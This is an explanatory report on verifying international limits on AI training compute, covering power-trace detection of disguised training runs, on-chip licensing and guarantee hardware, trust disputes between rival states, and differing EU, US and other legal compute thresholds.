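Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded changes in the current 10 million times a second. They collected 930 five-second traces, 680 of them while the chip was training or running inference on 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 came from 25 workloads without a language model, including sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

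The classifier sorted traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training", the most common category, would have been right 55% of the time.

That figure is for honest workloads. To test whether the classifier could catch cheating, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, to imitate a prover who invents a new one. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% for the hardest. An extra test raised this to at least 98%, but they designed that test after finding out which disguise was hardest, so the result is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has thought of.

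The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. With the same losses, the example run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 140 to 325 days instead of 100.

### Detecting training from a site's total power

A meter on a site's main supply measures the total power drawn by thousands of chips, and it takes readings far less often than a probe on one chip. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from such a site, so they simulated one. In the simulation, a single large job accounted for 90% of the peak power drawn by AI work, and smaller training jobs ran alongside it. The verifier had to work out whether the large job was training or inference.

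The rhythm of training drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow when they overheat or develop faults. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a sonar method that follows a tone as its pitch changes. In five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training and wrongly flagged 1% of inference. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third.

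They then tried eight kinds of disguise, and most failed. The strongest hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but when the verifier combined the evidence from a whole day, the method still caught 87% of 200 simulated runs. Watching for longer would not have caught many more, because in 25 of the runs the evidence didn't build up over time.

This disguise makes the model learn less from the same amount of computing, though it doesn't slow the chips down. In a test on a model with 30 million parameters, the disguised run needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, the example run would take 193 days on 29,000 H100s, or need about 56,000 of them to finish in 100 days. Whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model is unknown.

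The method detects a rhythm that training shares with some other activities. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that produced no trained model, including a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests arriving in regular bursts. Their classifiers labeled each as training at least 97% of the time. If a treaty allows training runs below 10^26 FLOP, the method would also flag sites doing only these permitted runs. It therefore works best at sites whose owners have promised to do only inference.

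Equipment that smooths the power supply could also hide the rhythm. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) notes that industry reports have documented the power swings that training causes and ways to reduce them, so a data center might have such equipment for innocent reasons. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between this equipment and the chips, which would require closer access to the prover's hardware.

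### Comparing the current with the declaration

A classifier can also fail on honest work that is missing from its training data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from an H200. When a small model was reading prompts, one classifier labeled every recording as training. The other made this mistake 2.4% of the time but completely missed one run of training hidden beside inference.

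Kimpson's alternative needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the current while the chip does the work the prover declared, then watches for readings that look different. The declared activities in this experiment were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, all with one 168-million-parameter model on one H200. The tests used 23.4 hours of recordings.

The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for only 29 minutes. The method raised no false alarms in those 29 minutes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to six an hour.

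The system's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. If the verifier leaves out a type of declared work, the system usually raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. But if the prover secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the system can miss later training without raising any alarm. In one test, this happened when training made up only 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording sessions and later run known training on the chip to test the system. They would also need several sessions, because with a short reference from one day, the system wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

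Despite the perfect score, this experiment is limited evidence of how the method would perform against a determined cheat. The disguises were not designed to defeat this method, and they did not include the one Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. A commercial data center would also have many more kinds of work to declare, and Kimpson did not test how well the method handles them.

### How much computation could a power trace hide?

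Enforcing a treaty that limits total computing requires knowing how much work a site did, as well as what kind. Power is a poor measure of the amount because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mainly on the number format.

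Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. The cost still ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some numbers cause more transistors to switch than others. The verifier has to allow for the higher cost. If the true cost was lower, the difference could have paid for hidden work:

**hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about declared work's energy + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation**

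The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The worst case comes when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity and hidden operations cost only 0.51 picojoules each:

- Uncertainty about the declared work leaves room for 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90 of the chip's capacity.
- Uncertainty about overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws, adds another 0.26.
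- The total is 1.16 times the chip's capacity for 16-bit work. It fits into the remaining 58% of the time because the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast.

This calculation assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheat at once, which may not be possible. But Kimpson and colleagues did run hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity while using no more energy than an honest run, so the real limit for an A100 is between 0.41 and 1.16.

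The verifier could narrow the range by repeating the declared work and measuring its energy. This would lower the upper limit to about 0.34 if the verifier also knew the clock speed of the prover's chip, but nobody has a deployable way to check that. Without it, the limit stays near 1. Two further assumptions bring the limit down to 0.059. The first is that hidden operations use at least as much energy as the operations Kimpson and colleagues measured in parts of a real language model. The second is that the chip always draws more overhead power than a cold chip does.

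If the 0.059 figure also held for H100s, a cluster of 29,000 could still hide up to about 5.4 x 10^25 operations in a year, just over half the example run. Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s using the chips' own energy counters, and they have no equivalent formula for a whole site. On this evidence, power meters are much better for detecting the rhythm of training than for enforcing a limit on total computation.

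### How many false alarms could a treaty bear?

A low error rate can still produce many false alarms when meters run continuously. If a treaty covers 100 honest sites with one meter each, a 1% error rate per five-minute period gives 100 × 288 × 0.01 = 288 false alarms a day, since a day has 288 such periods. Combining each day's evidence into a single decision greatly reduces the number of false alarms.

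| How the verifier decides | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year at 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Every five minutes | 1% per period | 105,000 |
| Once a day, at the rate observed in simulation | 0.15% per site per day | 55 |
| Once a day, at the intended rate | 0.1% per site per day | 37 |
| Once a day, with a stricter threshold | 0.027% per site per day | 10 |

The two middle rows use results from the simulated data center, where the method raised three false alarms in 2,000 day-long runs without hidden training. False alarms could be more frequent at real sites, since an unusual but permitted workload might trigger them for weeks.

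An inspection team that can make 100 visits a year could handle 37 false alarms. The political strain would be harder to manage, because nearly all the alarms would be false. If one site trained in secret for a day using the strongest disguise, the system would probably raise one true alarm alongside the 37 false ones. A government that treated each alarm as an accusation would soon have no support for the treaty.

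Nuclear inspectors have also had to deal with false alarms. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group gave the IAEA a numerical goal for false alarms in 1977, along with goals for the chance and speed of detection. The group called these goals provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Kimpson compares an alarm from a power sensor to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

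A treaty could follow this approach by having the verifier first ask the prover for an explanation, then recompute the work declared for that period, and send inspectors only if doubts remained. If the first two steps resolved nine in ten false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site per day would lead to about four unnecessary visits a year across 100 sites, which seems bearable. With 1,000 sites, the rate would have to be ten times lower to keep the number of visits the same, and the stricter threshold would let more disguised training escape detection.

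Sensors on individual chips would need far lower error rates. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 a day. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised alarms at once, as they would during a large training run. But a software update could also change the current on thousands of chips at once, so the prover would have to declare updates in advance and let inspectors record a new reference measurement.

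## Would rival states accept controls built into chips?

A chip can measure its own computation more precisely than a power meter can, and it could also block computations that break an agreement. Researchers call such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms, whether they are part of the chip or attached to it. A state that uses these chips has to trust whoever designed the mechanism and whoever holds its keys.

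### Meters and licenses

A usage meter counts the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory traffic and data sent over its links, but Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest kind of meter against an owner who wants to cheat.

A sturdier design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit controls a piece of logic the chip can't do without and has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have enough room for defenses against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

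A meter can only report its count, or it can also stop the chip when the count reaches a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such limits as part of a global "pause button" that would prevent training runs above an agreed size.

If the allowance can run out, someone has to refill it. Under a scheme called offline licensing, the chip generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and starts a new allowance. Because the number changes every time, the owner can't reuse an old license. In a version from the think tank RAND, a chip with an expired license drops to 1% of its normal speed. At that speed, the 29,000 H100s in the example run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 27 years instead of 100 days.

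Petrie, Aarne and colleagues explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that a licence that expires is more reliable than a remote command to stop, because the owner could block the command before it reached the chip. But expiry also lets the authority shut down a cluster by not renewing its licence. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying, so the basic idea works commercially, though Intel's customers don't have a government laboratory trying to defeat the lock.

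### Limits on links between chips

A chip could also limit how fast it exchanges data with chips outside an approved group. Whoever approves the groups would then control which chips can communicate at full speed. Inspectors could impose the same limit by controlling the cables, but a limit inside the chip would keep working after they left. One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, would restrict traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

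At 1 gigabyte per second, sending a one-terabyte model over a single link takes about 17 minutes. That delay would cripple ordinary training, in which chips exchange results about once a second, but it would be much less of an obstacle to training methods that need few exchanges. Ansari cites the INTELLECT-1 training run, whose sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has worked out what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training without also disrupting legitimate scientific computing.

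A draft American export rule could require a license even for an order of fewer than 1,000 chips unless the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and prevented buyers from linking them, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*.

### A second processor in a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A tamper-proof case holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign them. If someone tries to open the case, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. That circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

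The guarantee processors can add up the computing used to produce a model. Each one attaches a signed record to every result its chip passes on, and the next processor adds its own chip's work to that record. In the example run, 29,000 chips would each contribute about 3.5 x 10^21 FLOP. The processors could combine these records and reveal to the verifier only whether the total was above or below the limit. They could also show that no forbidden run took place by accounting for everything else the chips did.

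The same hardware can report on compliance with rules or enforce them. Its owner might volunteer for a temporary restriction that the owner can't lift before it expires. A government might require a license for large runs, or a group of states might set rules for everyone. Software updates, perhaps every three months, would let the rules change without a new treaty, and a chip that missed one could stop working.

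The guarantee processor can't detect how people will use a result. A program that looks for security flaws in a computer system does the same arithmetic whether its user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. A developer could also get around a training limit by dividing a system into ten networks, training each with 9 x 10^25 FLOP and sending every question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, so they suggest setting the limit lower to allow for this.

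They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years to develop. Early versions might have weaker security and simpler checks.

### The best designs for a treaty are the least ready

Ansari assessed how ready 20 hardware mechanisms are and how useful they would be in different kinds of agreement. The table gives his readiness ratings for the mechanisms that would be built into chips.

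| Design | What it reports or blocks | Who holds the keys | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage meter | Reports operations, or stops the chip at a limit | Whoever sets the limit | Needs research and development |
| Expiring license | Slows or stops an unlicensed chip | The licensing authority | Needs research and development |
| Limit on links | Blocks fast links outside a group | Whoever approves the group | Speculative |
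| Flexible guarantee | Reports on or enforces many rules | The owner, a government or several states | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval of training runs | Blocks a run until the parties sign | Several states | Speculative |

Ansari's central finding is that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty between many states are the least ready. This applies better to controls built into chips than to verification as a whole, because he also rates physical inspections highly for a treaty, and those could begin now. His ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may have advanced further.

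Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, plus four years to get them into enough data centers. If work began now, the controls would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough to impose them until sometime between 2032 and 2036. In the worst case, manufacturing would become too dispersed to impose the controls before they were in wide use.

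### The H20 dispute

A rival state might reject even a finished design. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had adapted for the Chinese market. To justify its suspicion of a chip already on sale, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for compulsory tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

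The next month Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. His argument also applies to expiring licenses, since anyone who stole the licensing key or found a flaw could disable thousands of chips at once. Chinese officials had no public design to check his denial against.

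American politicians have continued to propose such controls. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export license. The Chip Security Act is weaker because it would not give anyone the power to disable a chip. In November 2026, according to Infobae, Foster announced a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require operators to have licenses for advanced chips and each chip to verify its license before connecting.

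That proposal might suit an American export policy, since a smuggled chip would be useless without a license. An agreement with China based on it would confirm the Chinese regulator's suspicions, because China would be buying chips that stop working if Washington withholds a license.

### Published designs and dismantled chips

A rival state might accept a control it could check for itself, starting with the design. Petrie and colleagues want to publish all the plans and code for the guarantee processor and have experts from both sides question every design choice. Developers could build on OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for security chips.

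The obvious objection is that the designer always knows more than the reviewers, who have to search the whole design for a flaw the designer placed deliberately and that can look like a mistake. Publishing the design narrows this advantage, especially for a small processor built for a few tasks, but it helps less if the AI chip beside that processor stays secret. The AI chip could contain a hidden circuit that shuts it down when a certain pattern of data arrives, and the guarantee processor might let the pattern through because it looks like ordinary input.

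Both sides would also have to inspect the factory, because it could make something other than the design they reviewed. The chips would preferably be made on production lines used for nothing else. For Nvidia's chips, Chinese inspectors would have to work inside TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The parties could avoid some of these difficulties by making the guarantee processor separately in a country both accept. But that processor would have to keep up with all the data entering and leaving a very fast AI chip, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip down.

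Inspectors can't watch every step, so the parties could also take finished chips apart. If a factory put a backdoor into 1% of a shipment, taking apart 300 randomly chosen chips would probably reveal an altered one, as in the search for missing chips, provided the buyer could recognize the alteration. At roughly $35,000 per chip, a figure implied by the price of a large cluster, this would cost about $10.5 million, or 1% of the price of 29,000 chips. The supplier can't keep altered chips out of the sample, because the buyer selects it after delivery.

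Inspecting a random sample of chips works well against a supplier who alters only some of them. If every chip has the same flaw, inspecting many is no better than inspecting one, since an inspector who fails to understand the flaw in one chip will probably miss it in the others. Baker and colleagues list a related open research question: how to scan a chip's layout and confirm that it matches the code engineers used to produce the design. Until someone solves this for advanced chips, taking them apart will catch crude changes more reliably than subtle ones.

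None of these checks removes the designer's advantage, but together they would mean that anyone who planted a flaw had to hide it from hostile reviewers, factory inspectors and laboratories that choose their own samples. That could be enough for a state to accept a control whose failure it could survive, but probably not one that could shut down its data centers.

### Who could shut the chips down?

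To prevent such a shutdown, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a license could require signatures from all or most of a group of states. This would stop any one government from approving a forbidden run on its own. But when licenses expire, a government can also do harm by refusing to sign.

If the United States and China each hold a key and every license needs both signatures, either can shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each can approve its own forbidden runs. No two-key arrangement avoids both problems. With five states and three signatures required, no state can approve or block a license alone, though any three can. China's decision to accept the controls would then depend on which other states held keys, since if the other three were American allies, they and the United States could approve or block any license without China.

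The United States would have its own reason to refuse. It hosts about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it would lose far more in a dispute that stopped every chip.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips without a current license could still work in small clusters or run models that the parties had already approved. This guaranteed fallback could limit the damage from losing a license, but it would have to be very simple, because it would be hard to make owners install a fix if someone later found a loophole.

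Split keys also don't protect against a secret extra key built into the circuitry, so a state can rely on them only as far as it trusts the chip's design and the factory that made it. Ansari rates joint approval as speculative, partly because nobody has settled more ordinary questions, such as what happens when a government doesn't answer.

Under binding commitments, no foreign government holds a key. Each state restricts its own chips for a fixed period, and the chips prove to the other state that the restriction is in place. Neither side wants to go first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, restricting a few chips at a time. Each side would then risk only a small part of its hardware before seeing whether the other followed.

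### Reports without a veto

A state would give up less if its chips could only report. The owner would decide whether to share the signed reports, and the other party could treat missing reports as a warning, much as the IAEA does when a state locks out inspectors. Petrie and colleagues argue that this arrangement gives states no coercive power they didn't already have.

The designer could still misuse its knowledge, for example by hiding secret data in a report. The owner could reduce that risk by keeping the chips off the internet and passing on only short reports in a fixed format. The chip could still contain a hidden off-switch, but China already runs that risk with every Nvidia chip it uses.

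Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a working example of reporting without a veto. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the server collects data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and newer chips, the program also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

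Customers can read the program's code, but they have to trust the company that receives the reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in written testimony to a Senate committee on December 3 that the company was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). That commitment gives American officials a reason to trust the system and Chinese officials a reason to reject it. An agreement would need the reports to go to a recipient that both sides controlled.

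### Older chips and Chinese chips

Controls that start with new chips would leave out the millions already in use. Owners would have to adapt those chips, replace them, or open them to some other kind of check. Petrie and colleagues recommend studying whether a software update could turn processors already on the boards into simple guarantee processors. Operators could also replace the network cards that connect their servers and use seals, sensors and cameras to show whether anyone had opened the equipment. These measures would be weaker than a purpose-built case but could start much sooner.

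Chips designed in China pose a harder problem because Washington can't order Huawei to add a mechanism, as it can with Nvidia. If China agreed to add one to Huawei's Ascend chips, the roles in the H20 dispute would be reversed. China would design and make the chips while also being the party under inspection, and American experts would have to look for weaknesses that Huawei might have left on purpose.

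Ansari considers flaws added at the factory a greater threat from states than attacks on finished chips. A state laboratory could probably break into one sealed case, but breaking into 29,000 would be impractical and would leave evidence for inspectors. A factory flaw would be in every chip from the start.

A state with its own factories could also leave the agreement gradually by making chips without the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when leaving would be worthwhile. Suppose the other side would notice quickly enough to limit the defector's chance of winning a race to 75%, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and losing is worth nothing, leaving is worth roughly 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying. With a lower chance of winning or a higher risk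 of catastrophe, staying is better. Governments may disagree widely about all three numbers, and the 75% figure depends on inspectors being able to watch chip factories.

### Devices outside the chip

Separate devices can avoid several of these problems. Some of the network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues consider would work with existing chips, including insecure ones, and wouldn't depend on Nvidia's or Huawei's cooperation. Baker and colleagues also count Petrie's design as a kind of network tap, because its guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else.

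A simple external device is easier to trust than a chip with billions of transistors. The two states could design it together, build it from ordinary parts and order many more than they needed. The host could then choose some at random to take apart and install others from the same batch. A coil clamped around a power cable or a splitter on an optical fiber also can't switch off the chips, so the host wouldn't have to rely on assurances that the device couldn't disable them.

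On present evidence, a rival state is more likely to accept sealed external devices that only report than any control over its chips. With such devices, neither state would have to trust a processor designed by its rival, though the host state would still have to admit foreign inspectors. The devices also can't stop a forbidden run.

External devices also capture less information than a mechanism inside the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that verifiers could eventually achieve the smallest margins of error with on-chip mechanisms. The strongest network taps would require redesigned equipment next to the chips, and researchers have not yet shown that a verifier could use the copied traffic to confirm that a cluster did only its declared work.

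## Can jurisdictions agree on what to measure and where to set the threshold?

Sensors and inspectors can detect a violation only if the parties have agreed on what counts as one. Most laws and treaty proposals define a violation using a compute threshold, an amount of computation or hardware above which a duty applies. The main thresholds for advanced AI models differ by a factor of ten, and some of the rules for adding up a model's computation also differ, so the same training run can trigger duties in the EU but none in California.

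### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help identify general-purpose models, which must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind developers, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. A draft of the guidelines had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the smallest models among its examples came from academics and nonprofits.

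California's threshold is ten times the EU's. Its law, SB 53, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). It also covers developers who have only started training such a model (Goodwin, 2025). But most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

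New York's original RAISE Act used a different test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, and smaller models distilled from them with over $5 million of computing, according to A&O Shearman. Governor Kathy Hochul made amendments a condition of her approval, Davis Polk reports. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act adopts California's definition and revenue test and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

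South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds criteria on how advanced and risky a system is.

No known Chinese law imposes duties based on a published compute threshold. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for services offered to the public that could influence opinion, regardless of model size. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee proposed registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but did not specify the level. An agreement with China would therefore have to introduce a measure that Chinese law does not yet use.

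| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Over 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video generation | Document the model, respect copyright, summarize the training data |
| EU | Over 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California, New York | Over 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report, report critical incidents |
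| California, New York | The same, plus revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria | Identify and reduce risks, monitor incidents |
| US export law | Over 12 million aggregate TPP for Chinese and certain other companies | Get a license |

Deadlines vary as well. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and that period can start before training ends.

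Revenue tests spare small companies, but they wouldn't work in a treaty. A defense ministry's cluster has no revenue, and a new company may have billions from investors before it sells anything. The EU's rules also apply only to models that reach the European market, which a secret government model might never do. A treaty would need a trigger that depends only on computation or hardware.

### What the treaty proposals would ban

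Koopmanschap and Barten found thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared. The bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

| Proposal | Monitored or licensed | Banned | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Monitored above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | None given | Above 10^25 FLOP | None given |
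| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | Licensed above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Licensed above 10^17 FLOP/s, banned above 10^19 |
| Aguirre (2025) | Licensed above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Licensed above 10^18 FLOP/s, banned above 10^20 |

The first two proposals would ban the example run of 10^26 FLOP, and the others would require a license for it. Scher and colleagues would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, because a developer could otherwise improve an old model without starting a new run.

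Limits on hardware make limits on training easier to enforce. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s equals the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, which at 40% utilization would take nearly eight years to do 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit is ten times as high, so a cluster just within it could reach the banned total of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. Inspectors would have to check what that cluster was computing as well as count its chips.

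A low threshold covers many more actors. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 290 H100s for a hundred days, far too few chips for satellites to detect.

### Converting TPP into FLOP

The US limit on rented hardware and the EU threshold for models look unrelated until someone assumes how long the chips run and how efficiently. The Commission gives a formula for this:

**C = N × L × H × U**

Here *C* is the total computation, *N* the number of chips, *L* the running time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak rate, and *U* the share of that rate the chips achieve. For the American limit of 12 million aggregate TPP:

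- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 TPP per chip = 750 H100s
- 750 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 40% = 3 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s
- 3 × 10^17 × 31.5 million seconds in a year = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The American limit therefore allows a Chinese tenant to perform almost exactly 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is the EU threshold. At 50% utilization, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the yearly total rises to 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

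This conversion assumes 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same 750 chips could do 1.9 x 10^25 FLOP in a year, though their TPP would stay the same. The Commission, by contrast, tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double its FLOP count without using more chips or time. California and New York also count integer operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones. Read literally, the EU threshold would miss a run that used only integers.

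Developers who don't track their chips can estimate training compute from the model's size instead. For a dense language model, in which every parameter helps process every token, the Commission accepts the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters then reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens. A verifier can easily compare the estimates from the two methods. If the estimate from a prover's chip records is much higher than the one from its declared model's size, the prover has to explain what else the chips did.

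Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts estimates that a developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 9 x 10^24 FLOP might have taken 1.17 x 10^25. The example run's 29,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP only if an H100's speed is rounded up to 10^15 FLOP/s. With the Commission's more precise figure of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the total is 9.9 x 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold.

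### What counts as part of a training run?

The Commission's general rule is that developers count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. For the 10^25 threshold, this includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. If it merges the weights of several models or starts from an existing model, it also counts the computation that went into those earlier models.

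Developers can leave out tests of the finished model, experiments that only taught their staff something, and synthetic data that anyone can download. They can also leave out training the larger "teacher" model in distillation and training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

The effect of these rules is clearer with an invented model:

| Work | 10^24 FLOP | Does it count toward the EU threshold? |
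|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the weights | 1 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | 2 | Probably |
| Training a reward model | 1 | No |
| Testing the model | 1 | No |
| Abandoned experiments | 4 | No |
| Training the teacher model | 50 | No |

The EU total is 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. It includes the attempts that the model generates during reinforcement learning, which resemble private synthetic data, although the guidelines don't mention them by name. Without them, the total would fall to 9 x 10^24 and the model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. If the EU counted everything in the table, the total would be 6.7 x 10^25.

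California's definition counts compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so two developers could read it differently and both believe they had complied.

Leaving out failed work is fair to developers but makes a treaty harder to verify. If a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, the work saved in that checkpoint still counts because it remains in the final weights. An abandoned run appears not to count if nothing from it survives, but a power meter can't distinguish it from any other run. In the example, the developer's own cluster might have done 17 x 10^24 FLOP, not including the teacher model, while the developer declared only 11 x 10^24. The verifier would need evidence that the developer kept nothing from the other 6 x 10^24.

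### Distilled and modified models

A distilled model can inherit much of its teacher's ability for a small part of the computation, so it matters a great deal whether a rule counts the teacher's training. The Commission's annex leaves it out. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, interprets the guidelines as counting a larger model's computation toward its distilled versions. A passage that treats everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model gives this interpretation some support, but the annex is more specific, so it is the better guide to what counts. New York's original law would have covered expensive distilled models directly, without adding up their teachers' computation.

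In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this level is high enough to exempt most fine-tuning. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

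Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to retrain an openly available model that took 2 x 10^26 FLOP to train. The retraining compute is 0.5% of the original, so the EU wouldn't treat the company as the model's provider. The model still exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and California's definition sets no minimum share of compute for a company that modifies a model. New York exempts companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but whether the law covers a company that retrains one is still open to dispute.

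A government could get around a treaty's one-third rule by having four companies each add 30% to a model's training compute. None would exceed the limit, but together they would more than double the compute used. Scher and colleagues' separate limit on further training would be harder to avoid this way if the parties added up successive modifications.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

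Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), using data up to 2023, found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the gain had reached about fourfold a year.

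| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.1 x 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 4 | 6.3 x 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 | 3.6 x 10^24 | 1.4 years |

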